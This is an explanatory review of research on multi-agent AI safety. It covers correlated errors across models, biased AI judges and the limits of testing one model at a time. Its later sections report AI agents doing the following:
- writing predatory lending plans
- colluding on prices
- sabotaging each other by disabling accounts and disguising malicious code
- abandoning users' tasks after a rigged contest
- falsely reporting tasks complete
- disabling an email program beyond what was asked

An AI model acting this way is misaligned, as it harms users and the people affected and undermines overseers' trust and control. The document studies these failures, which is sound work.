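- *M*₁ has property *P* in any surroundings that satisfy *A*.
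- *M*₂ satisfies *A*.

*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that this rule never gives a false result for a class of communicating programs. It also proves that a suitable assumption exists whenever the combined program has the property. The second proof is simple because *A* can be a complete description of *M*₂. Such an assumption saves no work, so the method is useful when a much simpler one is enough.

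*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives an example in which two processes find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, *a* and *b*. One process subtracts *b* from *a* whenever *a* is larger, and the other subtracts *a* from *b* whenever *b* is larger. Suppose an engineer changes the first process so that it copies *b* and then subtracts the copy. If *b* changed between these two steps, the process would subtract an outdated value. The engineer must therefore assume that *b* stays the same while *a* is larger. The other process satisfies this assumption because it changes *b* only when *b* is larger. The engineer can then verify the new version without analysing every way the two processes might interleave.

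Circular assumptions need more care because they support some conclusions but not others. Suppose *c* and *d* both start at 0, one process repeatedly copies *d* into *c*, and another repeatedly copies *c* into *d*. The first can guarantee that *c* is always 0 if *d* is always 0, and the second can guarantee the reverse. Together they keep both values at 0. The first can also guarantee that *c* eventually becomes 1 if *d* eventually becomes 1, and the second can guarantee the reverse, but both values still stay at 0 forever.

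Abadi and Lamport attribute the difference to when each guarantee can fail. A process breaks the guarantee "always 0" at a particular moment, and neither process can be the first to break it. This argument does not apply to the guarantee of reaching 1, because a process does not fail to reach 1 at any particular moment. They therefore interpret a guarantee as a promise that can fail only after the assumption has failed.

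The same distinction applies to the two nations' AI systems, each of which waits if the other waits. They choose once and simultaneously, so neither acts first, and their conditional promises are consistent with both acting as well as both waiting. If they instead kept choosing over time, and engineers could prove that each system starts by waiting and acts only after it has seen the other act, then neither could act first and both would keep waiting. This would not help in the advertising game, where agent 1 acts even if agent 2 waits.

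Assume-guarantee reasoning would expose the problem with Spera's two agents before anyone connected them, though it would not make the combination safe. The first agent would be certified never to reach *f* as long as nothing supplies *u*₂. The second agent supplies *u*₂, so the check fails. Spera notes that the comparison is limited because assume-guarantee methods check a fixed combination against a chosen property, while agents may keep acquiring new capabilities.

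*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) reports that, for a component with a finite number of states, an algorithm can construct the least demanding assumption about its surroundings that still ensures the property. If the surroundings violate that assumption, the property fails. No comparable description exists for an agent built on a large language model, whose developers cannot list every way it might respond to another agent.

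Even a correct assumption protects only if someone checks it against the real surroundings. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2016) that engineers cannot complete this check until they know where the component will run. The paper proposes monitoring the surroundings during operation and raising an alarm when an assumption fails. For an agent that meets unfamiliar agents on an open network, that alarm may come only after another agent has acted.

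## How often do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Programs that never interact can still fail together if they make the same mistakes. This matters for AI because developers often use one model to check another, or ask several models and take the majority answer. Both methods work best when the models' errors are independent. Forty years ago, engineers tested whether human programmers' errors were independent.

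### Programs written by separate teams

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without contacting each other. A computer then runs all the versions and uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every version had to pass 200 tests before running on one million random inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

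Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out how this could happen without any contact between the teams. Some inputs may be harder for everyone. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. The average of θ over all inputs is *p*, the failure rate of a typical program. The probability that two programs fail together is the average of θ², which equals

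*p*² + the variance of θ.

The variance in failure probability across inputs is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise, two programs fail together more often than the product of their separate failure rates. Suppose each program fails with probability 0.5 on the same 10% of inputs and never fails on the rest. Each then fails 5% of the time, and both fail together on 10% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% of inputs, ten times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent across all inputs.

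The table compares this case with others in which each program also fails 5% of the time. A majority vote among three programs fails when at least two of them fail.

| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance of failure on a hard input | Two programs fail together | A vote of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (all equally hard) | 5% | 0.25% | 0.7% |
| 25% | 20% | 1% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 50% | 2.5% | 5% |
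| 6.25% | 80% | 4% | 5.6% |

Voting helps on an input only if each program is more likely to be right than wrong on that input. It makes no difference in the third row and makes failures more common in the last row.

Testing can reveal dependence between programs' failures, but it can't easily rule it out. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in ten billion runs. Engineers would need tens of billions of runs to check this. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

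### The experiment repeated with AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to AI coding agents. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 ways, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On the million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

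Programs often failed on the same inputs even when they were written in different languages or with different coding tools. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs had failures, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The main fault was a shortcut in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, as the specification requires. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle also contains them, so these programs could wrongly find that the points didn't fit.

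Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. About 68% of the groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst group failed 419 times, while the worst single program failed 10,469 times.

That one program accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures. The other 47 average about 173 failures, so a large part of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which helps a user who doesn't know which program is bad. But voting did little against the common fault. The groups that failed at all did so on about 416 inputs on average, close to the maximum of 419, which suggests that a group usually either avoided the fault or failed on nearly every input it affected.

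Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the benefit of voting over a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 competition-style problems. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then calculated the actual improvement from voting as a share of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently.

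| Programs voting | Share of expected gain, all groups | Share of expected gain, one model only |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 43% | 27% |
| Five | 44% | 24% |

With five programs, the chance of passing every test rose from 88% to 91%. If the programs' errors had been independent, it would have risen to roughly 95%. Mixing models helped much more than changing the prompt, but no mixture beat the best single model, which reached 98%. The study left out the largest models available at the time.

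### The same wrong answers

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) removes this effect by looking only at questions that both models got wrong and counting how often they chose the same wrong option. It uses two public collections of multiple-choice results.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong choices were random |
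|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after accounting for which company made them. Their estimates imply that in HELM, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both are wrong. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points.

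Random choice is a low baseline for judging how often models make the same mistakes, because question writers include wrong options that look right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

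Models also share errors when they have no options to choose from, so tempting options can't be the whole explanation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tested 15 small models that had to produce their own numerical estimates. Different models' average errors on the same questions correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the effect of extreme values.

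Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted about seven. Because of these shared failures, no system that picks one of the models' answers, by voting or otherwise, could have scored above 94.8%.

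The 17 problems are too few for a precise estimate, and Chen gives a range of 3.0% to 8.1% for the true rate. An error in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model, so even a few such errors would noticeably inflate the estimate.

### AI judges

Many developers use a language model as a judge to score other models' answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Their measure of similarity uses the probabilities that two models assign to each option in a multiple-choice question:

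similarity = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. Suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 70% on four-option questions. By chance, they would agree on the right answer 49% of the time and on the same wrong answer 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 3% of the time, for a total of 52%. If they actually agree 76% of the time, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

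Nine models then judged free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% versus 51%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65.

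A judge model can overrate related models without recognising or preferring them, because it is likely to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key and found that this overrated models less accurate than that one, especially those from the same company. It also underrated more accurate models, because their right answers were marked wrong wherever the key had a mistake.

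Panels of AI judges help less than their size suggests, because the judges often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When they were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%.

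Matching the answer key was unusually hard on this test because Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the "errors" were therefore defensible readings. But human annotators of the same items had an effective number of about 5.8, so ambiguity doesn't force judges to agree as much as the models did.

### Forecasts and markets

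In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three work like a single forecaster with some noise added.

The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so every model's error on a question contains the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters ignore the questions and independently pick numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half the events happen, the variance of the outcomes is 0.25 and that of each set of forecasts is 0.04. The correlation between the two forecasters' errors is then 0.25 / 0.29 = 0.86, which is higher than the correlation between the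 three models' errors.

All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias. These models are much less capable than those now in use.

Begin and colleagues simulated prediction markets in which agents bet on which of two answers was true. A market of ten agents running on the same model was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone, and adding agents, up to 40, did not help. The correlation between agents was 0.68 when they ran on the same model and 0.40 when they ran on different models. That drop would raise the effective number of independent agents in a group of ten from about 1.4 to 2.2. The questions concerned popular misconceptions, and most of the models were small and dated from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to stronger systems.

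### Monoculture

Researchers use the term "monoculture" when many users or decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models. In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that adopting a single algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall, as Begin and colleagues recount. Hiring is a common example, because an applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's software may face the same software at the next employer.

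Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview from any of them. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20% still got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the figure does not measure how many were wrongly excluded.

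The results changed when each firm could hire only one person and each applicant could accept only one job. When all the firms used the same model, applicants who found jobs were more likely to work for a firm they preferred, because the same people received several offers and could choose. The firms did worst when they all used one model chosen at random, and best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those recent models made more similar errors than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

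### Why models share mistakes

Models may make the same mistakes because some questions are harder than others, which is all Eckhardt and Lee's argument requires. Kohli tested this explanation by simulating judges that voted independently but made more errors on items that divided human annotators. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more often than the real one. Differences in difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the real panel's shortfall, or 13.5% when Kohli divided the items into finer groups. Goel and colleagues also found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

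Both results count against difficulty as the main cause of shared errors, but Kohli's test measured difficulty by how hard questions are for people. A question that people find easy may be hard for every language model. If "hard" means only that models tend to fail, difficulty explains every shared error by definition and doesn't help a developer prevent it.

Mistakes in the answer key are easier to rule out as the cause of shared errors. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5% of its questions as possibly having wrong answers in the key. Removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%.

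Related models share more errors. In the Hugging Face results, Kim and colleagues found that agreement on wrong answers was about 7 percentage points higher for models with the same developer and about 8 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. In HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. Developers who choose models from different companies may therefore still get nearly identical models.

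Overlapping training data is a plausible reason why unrelated models agree, but these studies provide little direct evidence for it. Spiro lists it alongside similar architectures and similar training on human feedback, without separating their effects. Separating them would require training comparable models on different data.

Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that people or other models have rated highly. The correlation between agents running on the same model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a 70-billion-parameter model. This is good evidence that preference training makes copies of one model more alike. It doesn't show that preference training makes models from different companies agree, because each comparison used copies of a single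 model.

Researchers disagree about whether better models share more mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that errors became more similar as accuracy rose, as did Kim and colleagues in their own study. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for programming, where the strongest models had the most distinctive failures. This may be because models that are weak at programming make the same simple mistakes. On one problem, four models produced 209 of the 254 programs that were too slow, and the strongest models produced none.

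The two groups of researchers also measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Two models can fail on different questions and still choose the same wrong option whenever both fail. The models Kim and Goel studied date from 2024 or earlier, and even Chen's newer set predates the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether the trend towards more similar errors has continued.

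### How much diversity helps

If two models check the same claims, they miss a falsehood together when both accept it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability of this as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which the models accept false claims and *r* is the correlation between their errors.

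Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0.36. They will then both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Replacing the second model with an equally accurate one from another family, which lowers *r* to 0.26, reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping *r* at 0.36 but choosing a second model that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%. A developer may therefore gain more by choosing a more accurate second model than by choosing one from another family.

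These correlations match averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured on 15 open models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

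A model's developer is a crude guide to diversity, and its behavior can be a better one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the text that 38 models wrote in response to open-ended prompts. It estimated how much structure two responses shared by measuring how much they could be compressed together, adjusting for length and the characters used. Pairs of models with less shared structure gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated sets of questions. Under majority voting, groups of five models chosen for low shared structure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

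Differences between models can also help in training. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, the stronger models improved more if they and the weaker models had made different mistakes before training.

A developer can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 out of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they both accept the true claim too. The check detects those 6 shared errors. In the other 4, both models reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and the check can't distinguish them from correct answers.

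## What do tests of one AI model at a time miss?

AI models can make the same mistakes without interacting. In a group, they also divide up tasks, defer to one another and compete for resources, so the group can behave in ways its members would not alone. Several experiments from 2026 found this even when every member was a copy of the same model.

### What the usual tests measure

A typical safety evaluation gives one model a series of requests and scores its responses. Developers publish many of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, separates results for harmful requests made in a single message from results for longer conversations. The model responded badly to single messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but it did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations.

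Other evaluations give the model tools and a task. After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also tested Astra on requests from real use and human red-teaming.

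These tests are worth running, since a model that readily helps with fraud will be dangerous in almost any group. But their results depend on the test conditions. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They measured how well the benchmarks agreed about which models were safest, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.10, no more than chance would produce. Some disagreement is reasonable because the benchmarks covered three different kinds of risk, but a model's good score on one benchmark is weak evidence of how it will do on the others.

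Researchers do test groups of agents. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 agent-safety benchmarks published from 2023 to early 2026, and nine were mainly about multi-agent risks. All nine used simulated environments and gave the agents a restricted set of tools. None tested whether failures cascade between agents in real deployments. *SoK* (2026) surveys 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. It counts 44 that are mainly evaluations, and 42 of those test an attack or failure.

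It is less clear how much of this testing developers do before releasing a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "multi-agent orchestration" among the capabilities tested, but a model can be good at managing other agents even if the group is unsafe. System cards sometimes cover products built on a model. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about its always-on agents, called dots, to GPT-6 Astra's card.

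Two of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues describe show why results for one agent may not hold for a group. In SafeAgents, attacks on a set of coding tasks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% against a group with a central coordinator. In AgentLeak, agents handled confidential information in fields such as healthcare and finance. An audit of only the group's final output missed 41.7% of the privacy violations, because agents also leaked information in their messages to each other.

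### The same model, alone and in an organisation

In *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to a single agent and to an "AI organisation", a team of agents with different roles. Both ran on the same model, which in the main experiments was Claude Opus 4.1, released by Anthropic in August 2025.

In ten tasks, a client asked a simulated consultancy for a business plan, and in each scenario profit conflicted with people's wellbeing. Shen and colleagues based the scenarios on real US enforcement cases, such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Agents with roles such as financial analyst or web researcher exchanged emails, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. Seven AI models from several companies then scored each proposal for business value and ethics.

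In the other two tasks, a project manager and several programmers wrote software. One program recommended news articles, and the other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. These tasks needed no judges, because the researchers could calculate article views, misinformation, treatment costs and missed cases.

In all 12 tasks, the organisation scored higher on business and lower on ethics than the single agent. The table shows the average change when an organisation replaced a single agent, with every score converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the result for a newer model, Opus 4.5.

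| Tasks | Change in business score, Opus 4.1 | Change in ethics score, Opus 4.1 | Change in ethics score, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten consultancy tasks | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | not significantly different from Opus 4.1 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

In one consultancy task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. Its most profitable customers included poor households and minority communities, who often refinanced their loans or paid late fees. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. The AI organisation proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes, selling them loans designed for repeated refinancing, and preparing documents to satisfy regulators. The researchers' summary, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual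 Agents*, gives the single agent 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the organisation 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

The news task shows how such a result can arise without any agent proposing it. The instructions asked for as many views as possible, with misinformation in less than 5% of the top 50 articles. In one run, one agent wrote documentation for the organisation that listed reducing misinformation as a goal, but another wrote ranking code that promoted articles likely to contain it. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were misinformation. The single agent also missed the target, at 20%, but its code penalised misinformation.

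### How solid is the gap?

Refusals could have explained the consultancy results, because the single agent refused more often and refusals scored close to the maximum for ethics. Shen and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without refusals. On the original seven-point scale, the single agent's lead in ethics fell from 2.92 points to 2.27, so about 78% of the gap remained.

They also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals for ethics, without telling them which system had written each one. They told the raters to judge what would happen if a company followed the proposal, so that cautious wording would earn no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated single agents 0.72 on average and organisations 0.38. The AI judges' averages for the same proposals were 0.85 and 0.42, so the human raters confirmed the gap but found it somewhat smaller. Only one person rated each proposal, and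 none of the raters was chosen for expertise in ethics.

The trade-off between business and ethics is partly built into the consultancy scores. The business rubric required the AI judges to check that a proposal addressed the client's problem and didn't switch to a more ethical one. A single agent that switched would lose business points for the same decision that earned it ethics points. This scoring rule doesn't explain why the organisation made a different decision, and it doesn't affect the software tasks.

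Some of the gap could also arise because a team can try more approaches than one agent, and the sepsis teams did explore a wider variety. A single agent with as many attempts might also have found cheaper policies that missed more cases. Comparing the two with the same amount of computation would help separate the effect of extra search from the effect of interaction.

### Why the organisations behaved worse

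Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and identified several likely causes. Dividing the work meant that an agent preparing financial projections could work without considering whom the plan would hurt. Agents that raised ethical concerns often got no reply. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Agents also tended to accommodate each other, so they added a caveat to a colleague's unethical idea instead of rejecting it completely, as a single agent would have.

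When a project continues without the agents that refuse, a group can stop it much less often than a single agent would. Suppose an agent working alone refuses a request, and so stops the project, 60% of the time. If five such agents decide independently and the project needs only one of them to take part, it stops only when all five refuse, which happens 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the time. If the five always made the same choice, they would still stop the project 60% of the time, so independence makes this group less safe.

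These explanations come from reading transcripts, so they are plausible but less certain than the gap itself. Review by another agent failed to prevent the problem in one news run. A programmer agent that had received no instructions about misinformation designed a ranking that maximised it, then asked a second agent for approval. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the design without mentioning the conflict. More generally, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

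Reorganising the team did not help much either. Shen and colleagues generated 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents with different roles and contacts. Some had a strict hierarchy and others had no managers, but these differences had little effect on ethics scores. The agents' instructions mattered more. As the share of agents told to ignore ethics rose, teams became less ethical but more effective. The researchers suggest studying monitoring agents and organisation-wide rules as possible remedies.

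The choice of model made the largest difference. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between the single agent and the organisation almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, both became more ethical, but the gap remained. The averages also hide a few proposals with very low ethics scores that Opus 4.5 organisations still produced in two consultancy scenarios, one about a car plant and one about an election.

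The researchers tested three other models only on the consultancy tasks, and those results varied too. Sonnet 4 organisations were less ethical than single agents, especially when their instructions told them to ignore ethics. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both as a single agent and in organisations, so there was little room for a gap. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send or format emails correctly, and their organisations did worse at business than a single agent. All five models date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

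### Copies that choose the same thing

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments with more recent models. Several of the experiments show what happens when many copies of a model face the same situation. In one, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, each agent in a group could build anything impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems, even though they could have discussed them.

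Identical choices do more damage when agents share a limited resource than when they merely pick the same name. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. A single agent using this tactic might get its jobs through quickly and pass a test of efficiency. The agents' common habit acted as a shared cause, and the agents were also coupled because each request used capacity that the others needed.

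Similar behaviour can also help agents cooperate against the interests of others. In a pricing experiment, Anthropic told three to eight agents with the same costs to maximise their own profits from selling goods. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weak evidence on their own, because fierce competition between sellers with the same costs also pushes them to one price. How far that price stays above cost is a more important measure.

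Groups can also achieve more than a test of separate agents would suggest. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws while sharing a forum. Agents running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws this way, while agents that each searched an assigned part of the code alone found 21. The group had an advantage because it processed about four times as much text and could search anywhere. Within the areas assigned to the separate agents, the two methods seemed about equally efficient. But only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so an estimate of what the model can find based on separate agents would have missed most of what the group found.

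A test with ten agents could also miss a problem that appears with 80. In the game-building experiments, Anthropic tested groups of 10 to 80 agents that had to combine their code into one program. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of contributions that made it into the program fell steeply as the groups grew, because conflicting contributions were often abandoned. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mainly by rarely working on the same files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still combined most of its work.

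### Groups that overlook what one member knows

In the next experiment, every group had the facts it needed, but most groups still chose wrongly. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option. Each agent also had some facts of its own, and together these showed the other option was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

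Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of 400 attempts. Groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time, so a test of the model alone would have shown near-perfect judgement on the same decisions. Human groups make the same mistake, often because members don't mention what only they know or don't press the point once a consensus has formed.

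The order in which agents act can also change a decision. In *Position: Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents decide on 5,760 invented loan applications. Four copies of a model acted as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each read the application and the opinions of the agents before it, and the last one decided. The researchers tried all 24 possible orders without changing the model, the instructions or the applications.

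With a small model, the approval rate ranged from 67% to more than 95%, depending only on the order of the roles. Approvals were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. Order also affected larger models, but the paper gives the range as 14 percentage points in one place and at least 21 in another.

Bajaj and colleagues report that later agents corrected about 20% of earlier errors with small models but fewer than 0.1% with large ones. The large models' agents agreed with each other more than 99.9% of the time. If later agents almost never overturn the first, the 24 orders amount to only four cases, one for each role that can go first. The first agent sees only the application, so an analyst who already knew that the others would defer could predict most of the group's decisions by testing each role alone.

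When the agents voted without seeing each other's opinions, their order no longer mattered, but another problem could arise. A fifth copy of the model read the four opinions and made the final decision. With the smallest model, this system approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those from people with poor credit. It treated demographic groups almost equally because it approved nearly everyone. A larger model in the same arrangement still distinguished between good and bad credit.

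### Agents with incompatible tasks

Agents can also conflict because their users want different things. Anthropic based one experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

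Every model assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage their work. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Anthropic's automated assessment of Mythos 5 had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. That assessment may have been accurate for the situations it covered, but both models resorted to sabotage in this one.

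The models differed more in how the conflicts ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, often after the agents had explained their conflicting instructions, removed their malicious code and asked a person to intervene. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. In some Mythos runs, an agent won by force and gave back access later, so a truce could follow behaviour that would be unacceptable on a company's real systems.

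A truce may also leave users' instructions unfulfilled. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed, without any user's consent, to settle the matter with a performance contest between the three languages. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. It won, and the other two gave up the tasks their users had set.

### Two weeks with agents in a shared workspace

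*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in a setting closer to ordinary use. The six agents had their own email accounts, long-term memory and the ability to run programs, and they shared chat servers with one another. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents for two weeks, and many tried to trick or break them.

The study describes 11 cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices to other agents. Some reported that they had completed tasks when they hadn't. One agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program to protect a secret and didn't properly check that the secret was gone.

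This method can show that a failure is possible, but it can't measure how often failures happen, because the researchers were looking for them. The study also describes unsuccessful attempts to cause failures, including one in which agents coordinated over suspicious requests, so contact between agents can help as well as harm. A thorough test of a single agent could have found many of the failures, since they involved one agent and the people talking to it, but the spread of unsafe practices required at least two agents.

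### How far does the argument against single-model testing go?

In a 2025 report that criticised testing systems in isolation, Hammond and colleagues warned that groups of agents could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* quotes this warning and adds that a group may also lack safety properties that its members have. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) had already found that people can misuse combinations of models that are each safe alone. The 2026 experiments support the general point that a good result for one model does not guarantee a good result for a group.

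Bajaj and colleagues go further and argue that safety depends on how agents are connected, not on the model. Shen and colleagues' results count against this claim, because changing the team's structure had little effect while changing the model sometimes removed the gap. The two studies varied different things, and a strict order of speaking may matter more for a yes-or-no decision than for a long proposal. But even in the loan experiment, the model mattered as well as the arrangement, since voting made a small model approve almost everyone while a larger model still distinguished between applicants.

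If the model matters this much, better training of individual models could prevent some group failures, and Opus 4.5 and Mythos 5 are encouraging examples. But developers would still need to test groups to see whether the training worked. Opus 4.5 improved on the news task both alone and in a team, but its team still scored lower on ethics than the single agent. Anthropic also found that more capable models were not always better at resolving conflicts and could take forceful action more quickly.

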